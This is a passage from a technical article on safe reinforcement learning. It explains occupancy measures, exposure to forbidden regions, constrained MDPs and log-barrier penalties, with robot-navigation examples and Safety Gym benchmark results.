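# Occupancy risk measures for keeping continuous-control agents out of forbidden regions

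## Forbidden regions and where a policy spends its time

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward after each, and shifting its behaviour towards whatever earned more. Reward alone is a poor guide to safety, since the route that earns the most may run through a place where the agent could do harm or come to harm. An occupancy risk measure adds a limit or penalty based on the share of time the agent spends in places it should avoid. The simplest version is a ceiling on that share. The log barrier is harsher, with a penalty that grows without bound as the share nears the ceiling. Both are calculated from the occupancy measure, which describes how an agent's behaviour divides its time among the situations it can meet.

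### A robot crossing a room

A wheeled robot has to cross a room from the door to a charger. The straight path is the quickest, but it goes through a patch of wet floor that the robot should stay off. Nothing physical stops the robot from driving over the patch.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks for problems of this sort. Its simplest robot has one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. The tasks involve *continuous control* because the agent can set each actuator to any value between −1 and +1. Hazards in Safety Gym are circles on the ground with no physical substance. By default, the simulator reports a cost of 1 at each step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, and it keeps this cost separate from the reward. The software link that Safety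 Gym depended on lost support in 2021, and Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, carried the robots and hazards over to a successor suite.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary in full. The *state* s is everything about the present that affects what happens next, which for the robot is its position, heading and speed. The *action* a is what the agent does at one time step, here a pair of motor commands. The next state s′ follows with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the present state and action. A decision problem with this property is a *Markov decision process*. The *policy* π is the agent's rule for acting, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The *reward* r(s, a) is a number the agent receives at every step, for the robot perhaps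 how much closer it has just moved to the charger.

The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

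J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where t runs from 0 to infinity, as it does in every sum over t below.

### The occupancy measure

Expected return compresses a policy into one number. The occupancy measure keeps far more of the detail. For each state and action it is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The sum is the expected number of times the policy is in state s taking action a, with later visits discounted just as later rewards are. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ makes the values d(s, a) sum to one, and each d(s, a) is a share of discounted time. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the weights (1 − γ)γᵗ as a probability distribution over time steps, the geometric distribution. If a run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, then d(s, a) is the probability that the robot is in state s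 taking action a when the run ends, which at γ = 0.99 happens after about 100 steps on average.

Some papers omit the factor 1 − γ. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (Zhang, Bedi and colleagues, 2020) uses an occupancy that counts discounted visits and sums to 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a share of 0.05 is a count of 5, so a limit copied from one convention to the other would be wrong by a factor of 100.

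The formula assumes that states can be listed one by one, but the robot's position varies continuously, and the probability that it stands on one exact point at step t is normally zero. We therefore define occupancy for regions. For a region B of states, d(B) is the discounted share of time in B, and the function that assigns such a share to every region is a *probability measure*. Often this measure has a density, a function whose integral over a region gives the region's share, and then the formulas here carry over with integrals in place of sums. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, define occupancy through regions from the start and note that a density does not always exist. For example, if the robot begins every run at the same exact spot by the door, that point has a share of at least 1 − γ, but the integral of any density over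 a single point is zero.

The *exposure* of a policy to a forbidden region U needs no density, because U is itself a region. With a finite list of states it is a plain sum,

d(U) = Σ d(s, a), over all actions a and all states s in U.

Chehade, Bedi and colleagues (2024) use this sum in *TRAM* to score trained policies against hazards that appear only after training. If the robot takes the straight line and is on the wet patch from step 20 to step 29 of every run, its exposure at γ = 0.99 is 0.99²⁰ − 0.99³⁰, or about 0.078.

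### Expected return as a weighted sum

The usefulness of d comes largely from one identity:

J(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ d(s, a) r(s, a), over all states and actions.

Milosevic and Scherf write out the short proof. Expected return is the sum over time of discounted expected rewards. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over state-action pairs, of each pair's reward times its probability at that step. Because rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, one can swap the two sums and add over time first. The coefficient of r(s, a) is then Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), which equals d(s, a)/(1 − γ).

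So expected return is linear in d, and once the shares are known, we can calculate it without tracking the policy's possible paths through time. The same identity gives exposure if we replace the reward with a cost of 1 for every state in U and 0 elsewhere. The expected discounted total cost is then d(U)/(1 − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is sometimes wrongly omitted in the literature. Kushwaha and colleagues define the normalised occupancy but write the return as Σ d(s, a) r(s, a), without the factor, and do the same for costs. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) also omits it, but correctly, because it includes 1 − γ in its definition of return. The error does not affect the choice of the best policy, but it matters when a limit on total cost is converted into a limit on exposure.

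### Which occupancies a policy can achieve

Not every set of shares is possible. The robot cannot spend all its discounted time at the charger, because it starts at the door and has to travel. The *flow equation* states the restriction exactly. Let μ(s) be the probability that a run starts in state s. Then every policy's occupancy satisfies, for every state s,

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

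where the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. On the left is the share of time in s. On the right, the first term is time in s because the run began there, and the second is time in s because the agent arrived from somewhere.

To derive the flow equation, we separate step 0, which contributes (1 − γ) μ(s), from the later steps. For any later step, the probability of being in s is the sum over s′ and a′ of P(s | s′, a′) times the probability of having been in s′ and taken a′ one step before. We multiply this by (1 − γ)γᵗ and sum over t ≥ 1. Re-indexing the sum by the previous step takes out one factor of γ, and the remaining sum over time is d(s′, a′) by definition. The shares total one without a separate equation, because summing the flow equation over all s gives total = (1 − γ) + γ × total, whose only solution is 1.

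An occupancy also determines how the agent behaves. Divide by the state's total:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ d(s, a′), with the sum over all actions a′.

If the robot spends 0.015 of its time turning left at a fork and 0.005 turning right there, it spends 0.020 of its time at the fork, and its policy turns left with probability 0.015/0.020 = 0.75. For a state that the robot never visits, this division is zero by zero, so the policy there can be chosen arbitrarily. Zahavy and colleagues give every action equal probability in such states.

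Any non-negative numbers d(s, a) that satisfy the flow equation are the occupancy of some policy π, which this division recovers. With π fixed, the flow equation becomes a system of linear equations in the state totals, and for γ below 1 that system has exactly one solution. The state totals of d and of π's true occupancy both solve it, so d is the occupancy of π. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) accordingly treats the occupancy, rather than the policy, as the primary solution of a decision problem. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) uses the same step from occupancy to policy for a very general class of state spaces, including continuous ones such as positions in a room.

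*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) states that policies and occupancies match one to one. This holds for *stationary* policies, which look only at the current state and use the same rule at every step, and only on the states they visit. Laroche and colleagues prove that a policy with a memory of earlier steps can share its occupancy with a stationary one. Their smallest example has one state and two actions, one that returns to the state and one that ends the run. At γ = 0.9, a policy that loops exactly twice and then ends has the same occupancy as a memoryless policy that loops with probability 0.70 each time, but only the memoryless policy's runs vary in length. Policies with equal occupancy have equal expected return and equal exposure, so no limit on exposure can distinguish them, even though their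 individual runs can differ.

### Blending two policies

The flow equation and the requirement that no share be negative are both linear in d. If d₁ and d₂ satisfy them, so does b d₁ + (1 − b) d₂ for any b between 0 and 1. The achievable occupancies therefore form a convex set. With finitely many states and actions, this set is a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. Lee and colleagues also work with a convex set of occupancy measures for continuous but bounded states and actions.

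For the robot, let d₁ be the occupancy measure of the straight route, which has exposure 0.078, and d₂ that of a detour with exposure 0. An equal mixture of the two has exposure 0.039 and an expected return midway between theirs. The robot can achieve this by tossing a coin at the door and following the chosen route for the whole run. A single memoryless policy, given by the division above, also achieves it.

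In each state, that policy weights the two policies' action probabilities by how much time each policy spends there, instead of averaging them equally. If the straight-line policy spends 0.06 of its time in a state near the door and the detour policy spends 0.02, the halfway blend must follow the straight-line policy in that state three times out of four. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) gives the weight in closed form for problems that use long-run averages instead of discounting, and the same division gives the discounted version.

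### The constrained Markov decision process

With return and exposure both linear in d, the safety requirement takes a compact form. A *constrained Markov decision process* asks for the highest expected return among policies whose expected costs stay within budget. For a single forbidden region this is

maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to d(U) ≤ δ,

where δ, the *tolerance*, is the largest exposure allowed. If the problem comes with a budget b on the expected discounted number of steps in U, then δ = (1 − γ) b. The conversion does not apply to the experiments of Ray and colleagues, who add up costs over a run of fixed length without discounting.

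Kushwaha and colleagues credit the theory to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Written in terms of d, the problem is a *linear program*, a linear objective under linear constraints, which standard software solves when the states are few and the transition probabilities known. Altman showed that a stationary policy is always among the best, though it may have to randomise. Luo and Pappas show, in their average-cost setting, that the corners of the polytope are the deterministic policies, that neighbouring corners differ in the action at exactly one state, and that a policy on the edge between them randomises only there. One exposure limit cuts the polytope with one plane, and an optimum then sits at a corner or on an edge of the original polytope. On a grid version of the room, the best robot under such a limit might choose at random in a single square and act predictably everywhere else. On a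 continuous floor, even that randomness can be unnecessary. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) shows that where no single state ever carries positive probability, deterministic policies achieve every combination of expected totals that randomised stationary ones do.

Ray and colleagues argue for setting a limit instead of subtracting points for driving on the wet floor, because nobody can work out beforehand which deduction corresponds to a given safety requirement. If the deduction is too small, the agent learns to cross the patch, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also report that, averaged over the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks, a standard algorithm with an adaptive penalty for hazards reduced the excess over the limit to under 3 per cent of the unconstrained version's, but kept only about a quarter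 of its return.

Another approach limits the variance of the return, which depends only on how total reward differs between runs. A robot that drives over the wet patch along the same path every time earns the same total every time, so its variance is zero. Chehade and colleagues argue against variance as a safety signal because a limit on variance would allow that robot and might reject one whose dry detour varies in length.

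## Measuring the time spent in a forbidden region

The tolerance δ limits the discounted time the robot spends in the forbidden region. Most experiments with robots and hazards instead count the steps the robot spends inside the region during a run, and an engineer writing a safety requirement would probably set the limit in seconds. All three measures are zero for a route that never touches the region. Any other route can score low on one and high on another, and none of them gives the probability that the robot enters the region.

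### Steps, seconds and discounted shares

Every Safety Gym run lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues allow an average of 25 costly steps per run. A step counts once, however many hazards the robot touches during it. The limit is sometimes given as a rate, which is 0.025 for 25 steps in 1,000. *Safe CoR* (2024) uses this threshold for tasks where the robot drives to a goal, and 0.02 for tasks where it presses buttons.

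Recent papers still use the limit of 25. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to every Safety-Gymnasium task it tests. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs its simulations on graphics processors, counts a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test runs is below 25. The limit is fairly generous on easy tasks. Ji and colleagues trained PPO, a standard algorithm with no safety term, on the easier of the two constrained goal tasks for the simplest robot, and it ended with about 48 costly steps per run, so halving that number is enough to pass.

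Ji et al. and Tomilin et al. both define their constraints with discounted costs but report undiscounted totals. If both limits are set to the same number, the discounted one is looser, because discounting can only shrink a count. Under the conversion δ = (1 − γ) b, a discounted budget of 25 at γ = 0.99 is a tolerance of 0.25. A robot that avoids all hazards for 138 steps and then stays in one for the remaining 862 has an exposure just under 0.25. It would satisfy the discounted limit, but its undiscounted total of 862 would be more than 34 times the limit of 25.

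The total cost equals the number of steps spent in the forbidden region only if each step has a cost of 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, the cost rises with how deep a two-legged walker's foot lands in a hazard. Exposure can't be determined from the total alone, because many shallow steps can add up to the same total as a few deep ones.

In continuous time, the natural quantity is the *occupation time*, the number of seconds the robot's path spends in U. Its discounted version is

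κ ∫ e^(−κτ) Pr(x(τ) ∈ U) dτ,

where x(τ) is the state at time τ, the integral runs from 0 to infinity, and κ is a discount rate per second. If the controller acts every Δ seconds and γ = e^(−κΔ), this integral equals d(U) for any visit that begins and ends exactly on a time step. A controller acting ten times a second with γ = 0.99 has κ of about 0.1 per second.

This relation matters when the control rate changes. Suppose a robot spends one second in the region, starting ten seconds into the run. At 10 Hz (ten actions a second) and γ = 0.99, the visit covers steps 100 to 109 and has an exposure of 0.035. At 100 Hz with the same γ, the same motion covers steps 1,000 to 1,099 and has an exposure of about 0.00003. Increasing γ to 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.999, restores the original exposure. The step count rises from 10 to 100, while the occupation time stays at one second. So a tolerance on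 exposure is meaningful only if γ and the control rate are given, and a budget in steps is meaningful only if the control rate is given.

### Early and late visits

A visit that starts at step m and lasts k steps adds γᵐ(1 − γᵏ) to the exposure. For a crossing of ten steps this gives:

| Crossing starts at step | Steps inside | Exposure, γ = 0.99 | Exposure, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.096 | 0.0100 |
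| 100 | 10 | 0.035 | 0.0090 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.0074 |

At γ = 0.99, the weight of a visit halves every 69 steps. At γ = 0.999, it halves every 693 steps, and the exposures stay fairly close to 0.01, the undiscounted fraction of a 1,000-step run that ten steps make up.

An agent can therefore lower its discounted exposure by entering the forbidden region later, but the delay can also lower its return. The robot from the previous section, which crosses the wet patch from step 20 to step 29, has an exposure of 0.078. If it first waits by the door for 100 steps, its exposure drops to 0.029, which meets a tolerance of 0.03 even though it drives on the wet floor for just as long. Waiting also multiplies its return by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, assuming it earns nothing by the door. Crossing at once in 37 per cent of runs and taking the dry detour in the rest gives the same exposure, and if the detour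 earns anything, it gives a higher return, so an optimal policy would not wait.

Hazards that lie late on the route are a bigger problem than delay. A second wet patch 300 steps from the door would get only a twentieth of the weight of one at the door, though a fall there would be just as bad. One remedy is a separate discount factor for costs, closer to 1 than the one for rewards. The drawback is that return and exposure then come from two different occupancy measures, so the single linear program over d no longer covers both.

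### Exposure and the chance of entering

The *hit probability* is the chance that a run enters U at least once. Exposure can never exceed it, because exposure is the average discounted share of time spent in U, and a run that never enters contributes 0 to that average while a run that enters contributes at most 1. Exposure can be much lower than the hit probability. A policy that crosses U for ten steps in every run, starting at step 300, has a hit probability of 1 and an exposure of 0.005.

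An inequality in the other direction needs a time window. Suppose a run enters U somewhere in its first H steps, numbered 0 to H − 1. It spends at least one step there, and the lowest weight that step can have is (1 − γ)γ^(H−1). If p is the probability of entering within those H steps, then d(U) ≥ p (1 − γ)γ^(H−1), and so

p ≤ d(U) / ((1 − γ)γ^(H−1)).

With γ = 0.99 and an exposure of 0.001, the probability of entering the region in the first 100 steps is at most 0.27. This bound cannot be improved without further information, because a policy that enters only at step 99, in 27 per cent of runs, and leaves after one step has an exposure of 0.001. For the first 1,000 steps the bound is about 2,300, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

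Knowing the minimum length of a visit makes the bound much tighter. If the wet patch is so wide that any visit lasts at least ten steps, each run that enters adds at least γ^(H−1)(1 − γ¹⁰), and the bound for 100 steps drops from 0.27 to 0.028. The bound for 1,000 steps is still far above 1.

A better choice of γ also helps, but the gain is limited. For a window of H steps, the bound is tightest at γ = 1 − 1/H, where it is roughly 2.7 × H × d(U). Guaranteeing a hit probability below 1 per cent over 1,000 steps with this bound requires an exposure under about 0.000004. Undiscounted counts give a simpler bound, since the hit probability is at most the expected number of steps inside. A budget of 25 steps therefore guarantees nothing about entry, and a robot could enter a hazard in every run while staying well within the budget.

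When a single entry is disastrous, it makes more sense to limit the hit probability. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) gives the example of a chemical plant that may explode when its temperature or pressure passes a threshold. It defines risk as the probability of ever reaching an error state and expresses this probability as an ordinary expected cost. Reaching an error state incurs a cost of 1 and ends the run. Each run's total cost is therefore 0 or 1, and the expected total, without discounting, is the hit probability. If the robot can leave the region and continue, the state needs one extra bit recording whether the robot has already entered, so that only the first entry incurs the cost.

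Ending a run at the first hit changes what a benchmark measures. *ROSARL* (2023) includes a version of a Safety Gym goal task in which hitting a hazard ends the run. If each step in a hazard has a cost of 1, a run's total cost can't exceed 1, so the average cost is the hit probability and every policy would meet a budget of 25. Other papers report the hit probability indirectly. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), which aims to keep the robot safe at every step, reports both the cost and the fraction of runs without any violation. One minus that fraction estimates the hit probability over the length of a run.

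### Many short visits or a few long ones

Two policies with the same exposure can pose different dangers. Suppose one policy enters the region for a single step in every run, at step 50, while another enters at step 50 in about one run in ten and stays for ten steps. At γ = 0.99, both have an exposure of about 0.006. Undiscounted counts have the same weakness, because 25 steps in the region in every run and 500 steps in one run out of 20 both average 25. A long stay on a hot surface is likely to be far worse than the same time split into brief touches, but if the hazard is a person's foot, the number of entries matters more.

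Averages over training runs can mislead in the same way. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the *cost rate*, the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. They acknowledge that a run whose cost swings up and down can have the same cost rate as a steady one, although the unstable run is clearly worse.

In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) proposed a measure of long visits called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each run, they divide the longest unbroken streak of costly steps by the length of the run. Algorithms collect runs in batches between updates, and EMCC uses only the largest ratio from each batch. They average these ratios over batches, separately for each third of training, and can restrict the average to the worst batches. They compare two paths with similar total cost, one with a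 longest streak of eight steps and the other with a longest streak of three. They argue that the second path is safer, and also more useful for learning because it explores the edge of the region, where the agent has to find out what is allowed.

They tested five algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on a small task of their own, Circle2D. In Circle2D the agent gets more reward the closer it is to the centre of a circular region, but incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside. Each run has 50 steps, with a cost limit of 5. In the hardest version, level 3, the circle has notches where the agent can get stuck. The table shows five of their results, with EMCC for the first, middle and last third of training. CPO tries to keep every update within the limit, and WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of runs. TRPO-Lag and SAC-Lag raise a penalty whenever the cost is above the limit.

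| Task and cost limit | Algorithm | Cost rate in training | EMCC by third of training | Cost per run after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D level 3, limit 5 | CPO | 0.11 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 | 8.28 |
| Circle2D level 3, limit 5 | WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Circle2D level 3, limit 5 | TRPO-Lag | 0.21 | 0.42, 0.19, 0.19 | 9.00 |
| PointCircle, limit 25 | TRPO-Lag | 0.17 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 | 74.73 |
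| PointCircle, limit 25 | SAC-Lag | 0.33 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 | 182.4 |

CPO and WCSAC spent the same share of their Circle2D training in the region, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC corresponds to a streak of about 10 steps and WCSAC's to about 25. This is the best evidence that EMCC adds information beyond the cost rate. It is weak evidence about the finished policies, since CPO's exceeded the limit and WCSAC's hardly entered the region.

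A policy can have a low EMCC and still be unsafe, as TRPO-Lag shows. Its agent drove straight through the forbidden region in run after run. Nine steps in the region out of 50 is 0.18, almost exactly its EMCC late in training. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading EMCC alongside the cost curve. A steady low EMCC with a steady cost above the limit means that the algorithm has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

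The comparison between algorithms is also uneven, because CPO and TRPO-Lag collected 10 runs per batch, or 20 on PointCircle, while SAC-Lag and WCSAC collected one. The largest ratio among 20 runs tends to be higher than the ratio of a single run, even when the runs are equally safe. This makes CPO's advantage over WCSAC more convincing, but it could explain part of TRPO-Lag's worse result against SAC-Lag on PointCircle. Each result is an average over only three training runs with different random seeds. Tomilin and colleagues found that, on their own tasks, three seeds leave a margin of error of about 40 per cent of the average final score, and five seeds about 22 per cent.

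Dividing by run length corrects for runs that end early, but it can make a short violation look worse than a long one. In a task where a one-legged robot has to hop without going too fast, a fall ends the run. Early in training, TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per run than a log-barrier algorithm, partly because its runs were much shorter. EMCC, which divides by run length, was 0.85 for TRPO-Lag and 0.76 for the log-barrier algorithm, so TRPO-Lag was less safe by that measure. But the same division makes a streak of eight costly steps in a run of 10 look ten times as bad as a streak of 80 in a run of 1,000. For physical harm that grows with time, the undivided streak in seconds would be a better measure.

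The longest streak of steps inside U depends on the order of the robot's steps, so it can't be written as a sum of fixed per-state costs. A constrained Markov decision process can still limit long visits if the state includes a counter of consecutive steps inside U. For example, the cost could be 0 for the first three steps of a visit and 1 for each step after that. The expected cost is then the exposure to a new forbidden region, the set of states where the counter is above three.

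### Crossings between two time steps

All these counts assume that the simulator or sensor detects when the robot is inside the region, but it normally checks only once per time step. At 1 m/s and 10 Hz, a robot moves 10 cm between checks, so it can cross a 4 cm wide cable or strip of tape undetected.

If the timing of the checks is random relative to the crossing, one check lands on the strip in 40 per cent of crossings. Each of those counts as a full step of 0.1 seconds, though the crossing took 0.04. The average over all crossings is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 seconds, which is correct, but the measured hit probability is 60 per cent too low. Random timing therefore doesn't bias an estimate of exposure averaged over many runs, but it does cause entries to be undercounted.

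The robot's position at each check is often far from random. A robot that starts every run at the same spot and accelerates in the same way is checked in nearly the same places each time, so the checks may land in the strip on every run or on none. Training can make this worse. If one speed carries the robot over the strip between checks, that speed has a lower measured cost, and the algorithm will favour it over speeds that earn no more reward.

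How easily an agent can cross a hazard between position checks depends on the hazard's size. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) uses a Safety Gym task with eight circular hazards, each 0.3 m in radius. At 1 m/s with checks at 10 Hz, a straight path can cross a hazard undetected only if it stays within the outer 4 mm. At 10 m/s, the checks are 1 m apart, so the agent can cross the hazard's full 0.6 m width between two of them.

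Sampling in space can leave the same gap. In a task from Tomilin and colleagues, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target without touching flat hazards, and the simulator checks for contact only at sampled points along the arm. A hazard narrower than the spacing between those points can lie under the arm without the simulator recording a cost.

One fix is to enlarge the region. The robot is always within half a time step of a check, which at 1 m/s and 10 Hz is at most 5 cm of travel. Adding a 5 cm margin on every side of U therefore ensures that every real crossing puts at least one check inside the enlarged region. The margin also makes near misses count as entries and inflates the measured exposure. The 4 cm strip becomes 14 cm wide, and an average crossing counts as 0.14 seconds instead of 0.04.

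A more exact fix is to compute what fraction of the straight line between successive positions lies inside U. This measures both entries and time correctly if the robot moves at constant velocity between checks. Sometimes the designer can avoid the problem by choosing a region that is not thin. If the robot must not cross a boundary, the forbidden region can be everything beyond it, as in Tomilin and colleagues' tasks that penalize the robot for leaving a permitted area. A robot that jumps past the boundary between checks is then still in the forbidden region at the next check.

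## The logarithm of the remaining tolerance

A limit such as d(U) ≤ δ only sorts policies into those that meet it and those that break it. A learning algorithm improves a policy in small steps, so it needs a quantity that changes gradually as the exposure nears the limit. The log barrier is one such quantity. It starts from the slack δ − d(U), the part of the tolerance that the policy has not used, and assigns to a policy with occupancy d the risk

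ρ(d) = −log(δ − d(U)) if d(U) < δ, and ρ(d) = ∞ otherwise.

The logarithm is to base e. As the remaining tolerance shrinks to zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the penalty rises without limit. The agent maximises J(π) − c ρ(d), where c > 0 is the penalty weight, with no separate constraint.

### One penalty in two notations

Zhang and colleagues proposed this penalty from the side of the safe states. Their S̄ is a safe set in which the agent should spend more than 1 − δ of its time, and their penalty is

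−log(d(S̄) − (1 − δ)).

Here they multiply their visit counts by 1 − γ, so d(S̄) is a share of time. Every state lies in either S̄ or U, so d(S̄) = 1 − d(U). The bracket becomes 1 − d(U) − 1 + δ = δ − d(U), so the two penalties are the same.

Chehade and colleagues use S̄ for the dangerous set and write the slack directly in terms of exposure. At an exposure of 0.02 and a tolerance of 0.05, putting the dangerous set into Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the logarithm of −0.93, which is undefined.

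The penalty is convex in d, so the penalty of a blend of two policies is never higher than the average of their penalties with the same weights. This holds because exposure is linear in d, −log is convex (its second derivative, 1/slack², is positive), and a convex function of a linear quantity is convex. With δ = 0.05, for example, policies with exposures of 0.01 and 0.049 have penalties of 3.2 and 6.9, which average 5.1. An equal blend of them has an exposure of 0.0295 and a penalty of 3.9.

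Return is linear in d and ρ is convex, so return minus c ρ(d) is concave on the convex set of achievable occupancies, and any local maximum is global. Some other occupancy risks are not convex. Chehade and colleagues note that the variance of a single step's reward, drawn according to d, is generally concave in d.

### Penalty and slope at a tolerance of 0.05

The slope of the penalty, its derivative with respect to exposure, is 1/(δ − d(U)).

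| Exposure | Slack | Penalty | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 3.2 | 25 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 0.049 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.0499 | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 0 | infinite | undefined |

Each tenfold cut in the slack adds 2.3 to the penalty but multiplies its slope by ten. With a tolerance of 0.05, an extra 0.001 of exposure raises the penalty by about 0.025 at an exposure of 0.01 and by about 0.1 at 0.04. At 0.049, it uses up the remaining slack and makes the penalty infinite.

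If the slack never falls below some number ε, the slope never exceeds 1/ε. Chehade and colleagues need such a bound for their guarantees on policies built by switching between source policies, which are trained earlier and kept fixed. They point out that the bound can fail for the combined policy even when each source policy stays away from the limit.

The penalty of 3.0 at zero exposure is the constant −log δ, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Counting discounted steps against a budget b instead of shares against δ also adds only a constant, because it multiplies the slack inside the logarithm by 1/(1 − γ). The barrier's best policy therefore doesn't depend on the unit of exposure. The coefficient c has the same unit as return, so if we rescale the return, we have to rescale c with it. Chehade and colleagues give the conversion for a return multiplied by 1 − γ, under which c = 1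 becomes c = 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

They also state the safety requirement as a ceiling on ρ. With δ = 0.05, a ceiling of 4 on the barrier means the slack is at least e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, so the exposure is at most about 0.032. Such a ceiling is therefore equivalent to a stricter tolerance.

### A short route and a long route

Suppose the robot's short route over the wet floor has an expected return of 10 and an exposure of 0.10, while the long dry route has an expected return of 6 and an exposure of 0. The robot may choose between them at random before each run, with any probabilities. A mix with exposure x has an expected return of 6 + 40x. Under a tolerance of 0.05, the best mix takes the short route in half of all runs and has an expected return of 8.

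With the barrier in place of the limit, the robot maximises

6 + 40x + c log(0.05 − x).

The derivative is 40 − c/(0.05 − x), and it is zero when the slack 0.05 − x equals c/40.

| c | Slack | Exposure | Runs on the short route | Return | Loss against 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0% | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 25% | 7 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 40% | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 47.5% | 7.9 | 0.1 |

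For c up to 2, the loss is 40 times the slack, which equals c. Beyond that, the robot takes the long route every time and the loss stays at 2.

Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* describes the solution as the point where the forces on a particle balance. Return pulls the particle towards the limit, here with a constant force of 40, and the barrier pushes it back with a force of c/slack, where slack is the distance left to the limit. With a smaller c, the forces balance closer to the limit.

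### Why the loss is at most c

Let d* be the occupancy that maximises return minus c ρ(d), and let s be its slack, which is positive because the penalty would otherwise be infinite. For any other achievable occupancy d, the blend (1 − b)d* + b d is also achievable, because the achievable occupancies form a convex set, and its slack is still positive when b is small enough.

The return changes by b (J(d) − J(d*)). The exposure changes by b (d(U) − d*(U)), and the weighted penalty changes by that amount times its slope c/s, with an error that vanishes faster than b. Because d* is optimal, the net change cannot be an improvement, so

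J(d) − J(d*) ≤ (c/s) (d(U) − d*(U)).

This inequality holds for every achievable d. If d also meets the limit, then d(U) − d*(U) is at most s = δ − d*(U), and the right-hand side is at most c. So no policy within the limit has a return more than c above that of d*.

If there are several forbidden regions, each with its own limit and barrier, each adds at most c to the right-hand side, so the loss with m limits is at most m × c. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove the same bound differently and write 1/t for c. In the two-route example, the loss reaches the bound because the limit binds and extra exposure is worth the same 40 per unit everywhere.

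Moving the exposure terms to one side of the inequality gives

J(d) − (c/s) d(U) ≤ J(d*) − (c/s) d*(U).

So d* is also a best policy when there is no limit and each unit of exposure carries a fixed penalty of c/s. This penalty is a *Lagrange multiplier*. In the exact constrained problem, the multiplier times the slack is zero, because the multiplier is zero when the best policy does not reach the limit. Under the barrier, this product is c. In the two-route example, the multiplier is 40 in every row of the table.

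The weight on exposure, here 40, also limits how much return a looser limit could add. At c = 0.4 the robot has a return of 7.6 with an exposure of 0.04. By the inequality, no policy with an exposure up to 0.06 can have a return above 7.6 + 40 × 0.02 = 8.4, and in this example the best such policy reaches that bound.

*IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2020) applied the bound to reinforcement learning with neural networks. The theorem as stated compares the constrained optimum with the whole barrier objective, including the penalty, but the proof bounds only the reward part. In the two-route example at c = 1, the return of 7 is within 1 of the optimum, 8, but the barrier objective is 7 + log 0.025, or 3.3, which is 4.7 below it.

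The other weakness is that Liu and colleagues assume in their proof that network weights where the gradient is zero are the best weights for the corresponding Lagrange multiplier. This holds for convex problems, but return is not generally a concave function of a network's weights. The derivation above also fails for network weights, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their occupancies.

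The bound can fail if the example changes slightly. Suppose the robot must commit to one route for all runs, and a third route has a return of 7.5 with an exposure of 0.049. This route is the best choice under the limit of 0.05. At c = 0.4, its barrier objective is 7.5 − 0.4 × 6.9, or 4.74, while the long route's is 6 − 0.4 × 3.0, or 4.80. The robot therefore takes the long route and gives up 1.5 in return, almost four times c.

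In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) recover a guarantee for trained policies by adding assumptions about the kind of policy the agent learns. The loss then also includes a term for what that kind of policy cannot represent.

### How large c has to be

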